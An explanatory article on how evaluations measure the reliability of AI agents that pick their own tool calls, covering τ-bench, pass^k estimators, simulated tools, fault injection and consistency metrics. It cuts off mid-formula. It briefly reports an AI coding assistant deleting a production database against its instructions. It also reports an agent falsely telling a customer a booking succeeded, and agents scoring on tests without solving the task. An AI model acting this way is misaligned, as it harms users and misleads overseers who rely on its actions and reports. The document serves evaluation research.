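# How evaluations test the reliability of AI agents that choose their own tool calls

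## What reliability means when an agent chooses its own tool calls

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call outside software, read the results and decide what to do next, until it finishes or runs out of steps. Companies let agents answer customers, change bookings, edit code and manage databases. An evaluation of reliability measures how dependably an agent does such work, rather than whether it can do it at all. With most software, a tester can enter the same input twice and compare the outputs. An agent given the same task twice may choose different steps the second time, and so work from different information. This variation is behind much of the disagreement among evaluators about how well a test with fixed conditions represents use outside the test.

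### One flight change, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support chat for a later flight home. The chat uses a language model with six tools, which look up a customer, read a reservation, search for flights, change a reservation, cancel a reservation and charge a card. The model has no direct access to the airline's records. It writes a request, such as to read the reservation with a certain code, and the software around the model executes the request and appends the answer to the text that the model reads next. Each request is a *tool call*, and its details (the reservation code, the date, the card to charge) are its *arguments*. The surrounding software, which presents the tools, passes on the calls and returns the results, is the *scaffold*. A *run* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of everything the agent wrote,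 called and received.

In one run, the agent might read the reservation first, see that the fare carries a change fee, tell the customer about it, search for later flights and make the change once the customer agrees. In another run with the same customer request, airline rules and database, it might search for flights first, promise a free switch to the evening departure and learn about the fee only when it opens the reservation.

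A reliability test of an agent tests the scaffold as well as the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pair of model and scaffold, and its results show why. The experiments used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must repair a reported fault in a software project. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average inside one scaffold and 34.9% inside another, so a reliability figure for the model alone would mean little here.

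### The definition, and the phrase that causes trouble

Engineers had a working idea of reliability long before AI agents existed. The current definition comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in its AI Risk Management Framework (document AI 100-1). The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls something reliable if it does its required job without failing, for a stated period and "under given conditions". For AI systems, NIST adds, the conditions are those of expected use, and the period can be as long as the system's whole life. NIST defines robustness separately, as a system's ability to maintain its performance across varied circumstances, including unforeseen ones.

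An agent that chooses its own tool calls partly determines its own test conditions, because what it knows at each decision depends on what it looked up earlier. This makes its reliability harder to define than that of a water pump, for which the tester sets the pressure, temperature and running time.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through a case from the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. It uses fault injection, in which the tester deliberately makes a tool fail or return wrong information. In this case, the tool for changing reservations reports success without changing the reservation. In the first run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In the second run, the unchanged reservation is already in the agent's context when it makes the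 same false claim. In a third run, the agent might never read the reservation again.

The tester gave all of these runs the same *starting conditions*: the task, the tools, the data, the permissions, the model and its settings. The *encountered conditions*, meaning what the agent met during the run, differed because of the agent's own calls. The first agent trusted a misleading tool, and the second ignored the refutation it had.

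For the purpose of counting failures, an agent that doesn't check has failed, because checking is part of its job. A tester who only wants to know how often the customer ends up on the wrong flight can therefore ignore the difference between the two runs. But the difference matters for reliability, because its definition requires the tester to tie failures to a condition. Failing one time in ten when a booking tool misreports is a different finding from failing one time in ten with the contrary evidence on the screen, and the same test case can produce both kinds of run.

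### What a test case fixes

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions without seeing the full state of the world. The hidden state includes the database, with its orders, flights and balances, and the customer, with an identity, preferences and a place in the conversation. At each step the agent either calls a tool or writes to the customer, then receives a database result, an error message or the customer's reply.

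A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let x stand for the starting conditions, aₜ for the agent's t-th action and oₜ for the observation that follows it. Let hₜ₋₁ be the history up to that point, that is, all earlier actions and observations. Then the probability of a whole trajectory τ is

P(τ | x) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | x, hₜ₋₁) · E(oₜ | x, hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where π gives the chance that the agent takes a certain action after a certain history, and E gives the chance that the tools or the customer respond in a certain way. By choosing x the tester settles both sets of probabilities. The histories, which appear in every factor, come about only during the run. A test case therefore fixes a distribution over trajectories, and each run draws one trajectory from it. The agent's chance of success on the test case is the total probability of all the trajectories that end well, and a single run is a poor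 estimate of that number.

If every tool always gives the same answer after the same history, E adds no randomness of its own, but two runs with different early calls will still receive different answers later. The distribution reduces to a single trajectory only if π is also deterministic.

The number of possible tool sequences grows quickly with the number of calls. An agent with 10 tools that makes 8 calls can produce 10^8 (100 million) sequences, even before counting different arguments. Most of these make no sense, such as cancelling a reservation eight times, and a competent agent almost never produces them. How much real agents vary among the remaining sequences is an empirical question.

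### Where two runs part

Some of the variation comes from how a model's output is generated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software that runs the model draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens; at zero, it always takes the most probable one. In practice, runs still differ at zero temperature, although they should be identical. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each, producing 60,000 trajectories in all. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and zero temperature did not narrow the gap.

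The cause is that computers round numbers, so a sum can come out slightly differently when the machine adds its terms in a different order. This usually has no effect on the text, but *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer, while in another answer to the same question "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. The two texts differed from that word on. The team also ran a small reasoning model on twelve hardware set-ups, always taking the most probable token. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, while with a 32-bit format it did not vary. The experiment involved no tools, so all of this variation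 came from the model and the hardware it ran on.

On a commercial server, the order of the additions depends partly on other users' requests. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which attributes most of the effect to server load, because the server processes requests in batches and the batch size changes with traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes the results independent of batch size, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Testers who run the model in-house can therefore remove this source of variation by accepting the slowdown, but those who rent access to someone else's server usually cannot.

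A changed word matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, because it can change the next tool call. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated variation in the calls by giving six models ten simulated tools that always return the same answer to the same call. Each model attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 trajectories in total. Similarity between runs of the same task averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. For vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of the arguments fell to 0.52.

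Different arguments did little harm in this experiment, and often they were two ways of writing the same search. Variation in the sequence of tools was associated with failure. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% where they were least alike. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps, but even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, which left little room for a late divergence. The coding runs of Bjarnason and colleagues are better evidence of early divergence because they are far longer. Those runs also often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies for solving the task.

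The tools add variation of their own. Outside a simulation, seats sell out, prices change and services time out regardless of what the agent does. Even fully controlled tools can magnify small differences in the agent's behaviour if the task depends on timing. *ContractBench* (2026) tests agents on tool responses that expire and on services that limit how often a client can make requests. It uses a simulated clock, fixes all randomness in the tools and sets the temperature to zero. Eight of the 33 tasks, including one that involves downloading a file through a short-lived link, still produced most of the variation between runs. The other 25 were nearly deterministic. How much runs differ therefore depends largely on the task, and an average over many tasks obscures this.

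The last source is the user. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and may reveal what the customer wants gradually, so the agent's questions affect what it learns from the user, just as its tool calls affect what it learns from the database. For example, a customer who mentions a second passenger in the fifth message changes the task, and whether the customer mentions the passenger at all may depend on what the agent asked in the second message.

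Scores often change little when a test is repeated, despite the many sources of variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, repeated its whole test three times for two models, each time with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Some variation comes from the grading. When a language model graded the same finished trajectories three times, the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points.

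These figures are much more reassuring for ranking models than for relying on one. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each task in a 500-task benchmark, its total score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.25/500), because luck averages out over many tasks. But the customer with one reservation would still face a 50% chance of failure.

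### What one bad run can cost

Success rates also don't measure how bad a failure is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, describes a case in which Replit's AI assistant for building software deleted a production database, the live data that a running service depends on. The assistant's instructions forbade this. The study counts it among the agents that had looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in deployment.

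This incident shows what a test would have to detect, although a single incident gives no failure rate and does not show that a better test would have caught the fault. A tester could have written the prohibition into any test case, because it was one of the starting conditions. But the assistant chose the deletion call during its run, so a test would have revealed it only if a run reached a similar point. If an agent makes a destructive call in one run in a thousand, five runs of the task have about a 0.5% chance of catching it.

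Evaluators have drawn three different conclusions about how to test reliability. Some think testers should repeat fixed tasks in a controlled environment often enough to measure how much the outcomes vary. Others want testers to deliberately change the wording, data formats and tool behaviour, because a deployed agent will eventually meet such changes. A third group trusts only observing agents in real or nearly real use, where users and live systems create conditions that no test designer thought of.

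## The case for repeating fixed tasks in a controlled environment

Evaluators who favour repeating fixed tasks hold the task, tools, data and settings constant, run the agent many times and count how often it succeeds. Another laboratory can repeat the test and compare results. If a tester changes only one thing, such as the wording of an instruction, they can attribute a change in the results to it, after allowing for chance. The tester also knows in advance how many runs the test needs. For example, 165 tasks with eight runs each make 1,320 runs. Failed runs do not affect real customers.

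Without this control, agents tested a few months apart may not take the same test. This happened with ToolBench, a large benchmark from 2023 whose tasks relied on thousands of live APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran four combinations of model and search strategy with the original settings months after the benchmark's release, and all four scored lower than before. Only 44.4% of the API calls they tried still succeeded. When they deliberately switched off some of the tools that still worked, scores dropped considerably.

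### How a test environment answers a call nobody scripted

An agent chooses its own tool calls, so a tester cannot write the tools' replies in advance. The simplest workaround is to record replies from real tools once and replay them, but this fails when the agent makes a call that nobody recorded.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They recorded calls to 993 real tools, such as one that looks up when someone registered a web domain, and then ran a small model and 15 further-trained versions of it against the recordings. Of the agents' 124,765 calls, 33.1% matched a recorded call exactly. For the rest, a second language model returned the recorded reply to a call it judged equivalent (18.4% of all calls), wrote a new reply (13.8%), or rejected the call with an error message (34.7%).

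The team argues that most of the rejected calls were bad. In failed runs, 66.8% of the calls differed greatly from any recorded call, while in successful runs 75.8% matched the known solution exactly. But the same pattern would appear if the error messages had caused some of the failures, because an agent that takes a valid but unrecorded route gets an error and may never finish. Some agents did succeed by other routes, as 13.8% of the calls in successful runs also differed greatly from the recordings.

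More fundamentally, replay suits only tools that change nothing. Lu, Wang and colleagues kept 240 of roughly 3,000 servers, partly because they excluded every server that stores data from earlier calls or requires a login. An airline's reservation system does both. If an agent changed a passenger's flight, a recording of the reservation made before the change would still show the old flight.

A simulator with its own database solves this problem. The tester writes working copies of the tools in ordinary code, lets them read and change a small database, and resets the database before each run. Any call in the right format then gets an answer that reflects the agent's earlier actions, even if the tester never thought of that call. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline and an online shop this way, and *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone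 with 34 tools. If an agent in *ToolSandbox* tries to send a text message while the cellular service is off, it gets a connection error and has to turn the service on before trying again. If the phone is also in low battery mode, the agent must turn that off first.

The drawback is that somebody has to write and check the copies. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office assistants, compares its copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack with replies from real accounts, and reports 11 recurring types of bug in the copies and 65 peculiarities of the real services. Error messages are especially easy to get wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the office application Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. A baseline simulator returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific codes. An agent that uses those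 codes to decide what to try next would behave differently in the two environments.

Writing copies of hundreds of tools takes too long, so many testers have a language model make up the tools' replies. ToolEmu, which Yao and colleagues discuss as earlier work, did this to study risky behaviour without building the tools. A customer-support benchmark from October 2026 uses the same method for 281 tools from a company's production catalogue. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives three reasons for avoiding the live tools: they limit the number of requests, a test could change real customer data, and many have no separate test version.

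When a model imitates a tool, it brings back some of the randomness that the tester wanted to remove. In the earlier notation, E is no longer fixed, because the same call after the same history can get different replies. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the imitating model draws on a store of its earlier replies. This does not ensure that the replies are correct. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the imitating model itself and grades it against results that program code has verified, since using another model to grade its invented replies would be circular.

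Live services are realistic and don't have to be simulated, but they change between runs, as ToolBench's users discovered. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) gives this instability as the reason most tool-use benchmarks simulate their APIs. To make ToolBench more stable, Guo and colleagues built a server that first looks for a recorded reply, then tries the real API, and uses GPT-4 Turbo to imitate the API only if both fail. The server saves each new reply, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same reply. A successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), replaces GPT-4 Turbo with a model trained to mimic more than 7,000 real APIs.

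In these 2026 benchmarks, the method of reproducing tools depends on how many there are. *ClawsBench* uses hand-built copies of five services, the customer-support benchmark imitates 281 tools, and *Firefly* combines recordings with imitation for nearly a thousand. The method matters when comparing reliability figures because an error message from the test environment counts against the agent.

### How τ-bench works

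τ-bench has 165 tasks, divided between the shop and the airline. *CAST* (2026), which describes a training method for agents and tests it on τ-bench, gives the size of the shop: 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with 15 tools, of which seven can change the database.

Before each run, the software loads a fresh copy of the database. The agent receives descriptions of the tools and a written policy that covers, for example, which tickets it may change and what it must first confirm with the customer. The model that plays the customer receives a short description, hidden from the agent, of who the customer is and what they want.

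The customer model writes the opening message. The agent then either replies to the customer or calls a tool, and each tool is a Python function that always returns the same result for the same state of the database. When the customer model ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The run scores 1 if the two match and the agent has told the customer any information that the task requires, and 0 otherwise.

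Suppose the policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets, and the customer insists on changing one. The correct final database is then identical to the original, so an agent that gives in after the fourth request fails. An agent that refuses passes, but one that did nothing would pass too, so a tester needs other tasks to tell them apart.

τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and, by design, ignores the steps the agent took. This suits agents that choose their own calls, because an agent can read the reservation before or after searching for flights without affecting the final database. Since several sequences of actions can lead to the same database, Lu, Holleis and colleagues overstate the problem when they criticise τ-bench for accepting only one predetermined sequence. τ-bench does miss harm that doesn't change the database, so an agent could open a stranger's reservation,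 read out the address and still pass.

*ToolSandbox* therefore also grades the steps. Each task has *milestones*, events that must happen, and *minefields*, events that must not. For the text message, the agent has to switch on the cellular service and look up the contact, in either order, then send the message, and the right text has to end up in the message database. A program searches for the best match between these events and what happened in the run, respecting the required order, and computes a score between 0 and 1. Any minefield event reduces the score to zero. In one task, the agent has to work out a time difference but has no means of finding the current time. Calling the time-difference tool is a minefield event there, because the agent must have invented an argument to do so.

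τ-bench's original results are now of historical interest. In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of solving a shop task in all of eight runs was below 25%. The design has lasted better. Its successor τ²-bench, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, much as a real customer restarts a phone on request. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in ten domains that still grades by exact comparison of the final database.

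### From repeated runs to pass^k

The 25% figure refers to pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. The tester doesn't know p, only that c of n runs succeeded.

Substituting c/n for p gives an estimate that is too high on average. Suppose an agent has p = 0.5 and a tester runs it twice to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 0.25. The formula (c/n)² gives 1 if both runs succeed (a 25% chance), 0.25 if one succeeds (a 50% chance), and 0 if neither does. The average estimate is 0.375.

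Counting groups of runs avoids this error. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs, where C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient, and C(c,k) of these groups contain only successes. The estimate is the fraction of all-success groups:

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Each group of k runs contains only successes with probability p^k, so the expected value of the fraction is also p^k. The tester computes the fraction for each task and averages the results. In the example with two runs, the formula gives 1 after two successes and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.25.

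Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four runs and 15 ways to choose four successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The older measure pass@k estimates the chance of at least one success in k runs, using 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). Because only two of the eight runs failed, every group of four contains a success, and pass@4 is 1. This is only an estimate. If the true success rate were 75%, all four runs would fail in about one of every 256 sets of four.

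Both measures remain in use, and *T1-Bench* (2026) reports them together. Pass@4 is useful to a programmer who can test four versions of a piece of code and keep the best one, while pass^4 is more useful to an airline whose next four customers all want their flights changed.

The estimate for a single task is crude, especially when n equals k, because it can then only be 0 or 1. Running each task more than k times makes the estimate steadier.

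The measure also separates agents with the same average score. A consistent agent might always solve the same 60% of tasks and never solve the others, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving every task. Both have a mean accuracy of 60%, but the consistent agent has a pass^5 of 0.60 and the erratic agent has a pass^5 of 0.6^5, or about 0.08. If runs are independent, any other agent with the same mean has a pass^5 between these values.

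Which agent is more useful depends on the work. A company that finds out which tasks the consistent agent can do can assign it those and leave the rest to staff, but the erratic agent is unsafe to leave alone with any task. Where mistakes are easy to detect and undo, the erratic agent benefits more from repeated attempts. Within five attempts it solves 99% of tasks at least once, while the consistent agent still solves 60%. A second attempt doesn't help when the mistake is a payment that nobody can reverse.

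### These tasks, or tasks like them

Even an exact success rate on 165 tasks leaves open how the agent would do on similar tasks outside the benchmark. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), a summary of the agency's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the larger population of items similar to them. (A separate NIST document, AI 800-2, deals with how to run benchmarks.)

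The difference determines how much repetition can achieve. Suppose a benchmark has N items drawn at random from the larger population, the agent attempts each item m times, and pᵢ is its chance of success on item i. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the average score has a variance of

Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(N·m)

where E here means the average over items. The left-hand term comes from the choice of items, and the right-hand term comes from luck within each item. More runs per item shrink the right-hand term towards zero and do nothing to the left-hand one. For benchmark accuracy the items are given, so only luck within items matters, and enough repetition removes nearly all the uncertainty.

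For either of the two agents with 60% accuracy, running 100 tasks once each gives an estimate of generalized accuracy with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce this to 1.5 points for the erratic agent. For the consistent agent it stays at 4.9 because every further run of a task repeats the first result, so a more precise estimate requires more tasks.

NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data from 22 language models. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. Their results on the table questions were more consistent within each question than on the logic questions, but varied more between questions.

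NIST recommends that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method often gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions about the data. NIST also warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, so a model that clearly leads on a leaderboard may not lead on similar questions. The three benchmarks in the analysis consist of questions without tools, but the distinction between the two kinds of accuracy also applies to tasks with tools.

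But generalized accuracy covers only similar items, such as another customer with another reservation. It covers a booking system that times out only if the original items included such cases.

### What repetition revealed about computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used repeated runs to look for the causes of unreliability. Their agents operate a computer through its screen by clicking and typing. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work such as adding a row to a spreadsheet, and a program checks the result of each run. One agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so on about 42% of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

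For the main experiments, the team ran every task three times, changed one thing, then ran each task three more times. It counted a task as reliably solved if all three runs succeeded. To judge whether a change mattered, the team used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that became reliably solved or stopped being so. If g tasks were gained and l were lost, the test statistic is (g − l)²/(g + l), and a large value is unlikely to be due to chance. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also detects smaller shifts, such as from one success in three to two. Both tests compare results on the same task before and after the change, so they need a fixed set of tasks.

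The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clearer instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

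Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 considerably, and it gained 48 more reliable tasks than it lost. Kimi's net gain was 9, which was not statistically significant under McNemar's test, although its number of successes per task did rise significantly. Feedback after a failure helped all three agents more than clearer instructions did. This feedback came from another language model, which played the user and knew what the checking program expected. Real users seldom know so precisely what they want, so these results are probably close to the best that feedback can achieve.

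Randomness in choosing words was a minor cause. The team removed it from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for a Qwen model. For all three models, pass^3 stayed well below the average success rate, which was 0.293 for Qwen. The two numbers would have been equal if both the agent and the computer had behaved identically every time, so some variation must have remained. It was most likely in the simulated desktop, even though the testers had fixed everything they could.

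The team also wrote plans based on each agent's earlier successes and failures and gave them to the agent for its next attempts. When the agents started with the clearer instructions, two rounds of this raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424, while Claude's fell slightly, from 0.673 to 0.662. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores will soon be out of date. The comparisons between settings will stay useful for longer. They are the best evidence for repeating fixed tasks, because tests whose tasks change from run to run could hardly have separated the effect of vague instructions from that of random word choice.

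### Wrong answer keys and untested conditions

The gain from clearer instructions also complicates the case for fixed tasks, because part of the unreliability that OSWorld measured came from requirements in the checking program that the instructions never mentioned. In one task, the agent has to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using his Google Scholar page. The rewritten instruction specifies six columns, says which of the page's two sets of citation figures to use, and explains where to find the link for the last column. Under the original wording, an agent could fail by making a different sensible choice. El Filali and Bedar (2026) note more generally in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a failure may reflect an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up rather than a lack of ability. But real customers also give vague instructions, and an agent that guesses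 differently each time is unreliable for them.

ToolBench had a worse problem with grading. A language model first decided whether each task was solvable, and unsolvable tasks counted as passed. When Guo and colleagues repeated the grading on the same 200 tasks, the number judged solvable ranged from 116 to 168. In one comparison, one search strategy scored 50.5% and another 33.0%, even though the grader had marked fewer of the first strategy's answers as correct (17 against 19). The repaired benchmark uses a fixed list of 765 tasks, out of 1,100, that a panel of three models judged solvable.

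A wrong answer key is harder to notice because it causes the same grading error in every run. Repetition helps a little. If several strong agents fail a task in every run, the tester has good reason to check the key.

The simulated customer can also spoil a run. Lu, Holleis and colleagues read 1,032 conversations and found that a model playing the customer, when told only the customer's goal, invented facts in 12.4% of them and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. Telling the model what the customer does and doesn't know, and showing it sample conversations, reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. The combined rate was close to 8% with each of three agents, so comparisons between agents remain fair. The errors affect the absolute level of pass^k more. If every such error made the run fail, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 0.92^8, or about 0.51. Only comparisons with real users can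 show whether simulated customers resemble real ones.

Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that agents can also use their tools to score on a test without solving the task as intended.

Testers can correct flaws in answer keys and simulated customers, and close loopholes, while keeping the test fixed. A more serious objection is that repeating a task tests the agent only under the conditions the tester set. If an agent completes a task 300 times without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that task is below about 1%, but only with the same wording, database and tools. A thousand more runs would lower that bound but wouldn't show what the agent does when the reservation system is slow or returns dates in another format.

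Defenders of fixed tasks can reply that bad results are still informative. If an agent fails one flight change in four when every tool works, and the answer key is right, an airline has little reason to expect it to do better on a busy day. Good results are weaker evidence of how the agent will perform in other conditions, so Rabanser and colleagues, in the Princeton study, measure consistency across repeated runs separately from robustness to changed conditions.

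## The case for varying the test conditions

An update to an airline's reservation system may change the date format from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025", or rename the field that holds the flight number. The system may also refuse requests when too many arrive at once. Customers make typing errors and leave out words. Some evaluators therefore build these kinds of conditions into their tests. They use *perturbations*, which alter the prompt, the data format or the tool interface without changing the meaning of the task. They also use fault injection, as SSCBench does with its booking tool that falsely reports success.

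Testers can vary a test without changing its answer key. A customer who writes "pls move my flight to tmrw" wants the same final database as one who asks in full sentences, so testers can compare the agent's success with and without the change. Software engineers have long used this method, called metamorphic testing, on programs. Other industries also test equipment outside its normal conditions. In a Princeton study that applies this thinking to agents, Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation standards for testing hardware under extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning.

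### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

The study divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent can recognize when it is likely to fail. Safety depends on how much harm its failures cause.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from March 2024 and the newest from May 2026. Some of the tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. The others were 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The team excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times under unchanged conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team then tested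 the agents again with rephrased prompts, with changed data formats and with faults.

The table lists the twelve metrics and gives the lowest and highest scores on each among the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
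| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Trajectory, types of action | Runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Trajectory, order of actions | Runs use the same actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
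| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on tasks the agent solves | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of the above together | 0.43–0.84 |
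| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

### How the consistency scores work

If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

C_out = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the metric is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

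An agent that solves a task exactly half the time should score 0, and with a very large number of runs it would come close. But five runs cannot split evenly. All five agree in 1 of 16 cases, they split four to one in 5 of 16, and they split three to two in 10 of 16. The average score is therefore

(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.04) / 16 = 0.2

With K runs and a true success rate of p, the average score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. The excess over (2p − 1)² shrinks as K grows, falling to 0.02 with fifty runs at p = 0.5, so scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

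An earlier version of the study mistakenly used a harsher formula. With five runs, it overestimated the variance by 25%, so every task with mixed results scored below zero and the software raised the score to 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three. Princeton University credits four readers with spotting the error.

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although the study presents its metrics as independent of it. Constant failure scores 1, so an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time loses almost all its points on that task. The tracker's scores therefore dip at middling accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87. A broken test can also raise the score by making agents fail every time. The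 team discovered that its GAIA scaffold lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents had failed every task that required it.

Two more metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. Five runs form ten pairs, and the study averages over all pairs and tasks:

C_types = 1 − average of JSD(pᵢ, pⱼ)

C_order = 1 − average of d(aᵢ, aⱼ) / max(|aᵢ|, |aⱼ|)

In the formula for types, pᵢ is the share of each type of action in run i. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. In the formula for order, aᵢ is the ordered list of actions and |aᵢ| is its length. The distance d is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other.

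Suppose an agent reads the reservation, searches for flights and makes the change in one run, and searches, reads and makes the change in another. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for types is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two replacements out of three actions, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The order can matter even when both runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking whether the item is in stock. If it were interrupted halfway through, some customers would be charged without having an order.

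Across the 15 agents, the scores on the tracker average 0.84 for types and 0.70 for order. The study concludes that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them. The conclusion is plausible, but the formulas exaggerate the evidence for it. The score for order cannot be higher than the score for types, so some gap in this direction is almost certain. A gap can also appear when the order is unchanged. If the second run had read the reservation, searched twice and then made the change, the scores would be about 0.98 for types and 0.75 for order.

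### Changing the wording and the data

The team had GPT-4o rephrase each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer wrote this way throughout the conversation.

The changes to data formats resembled those a software update might bring. In one example from τ-bench, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the whole reply arrived inside an extra layer of labels. The tools also took differently named arguments, but the test software translated the names back before running the tool, so the database behaved as before.

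All three robustness metrics compare accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. For faults, the formula is

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

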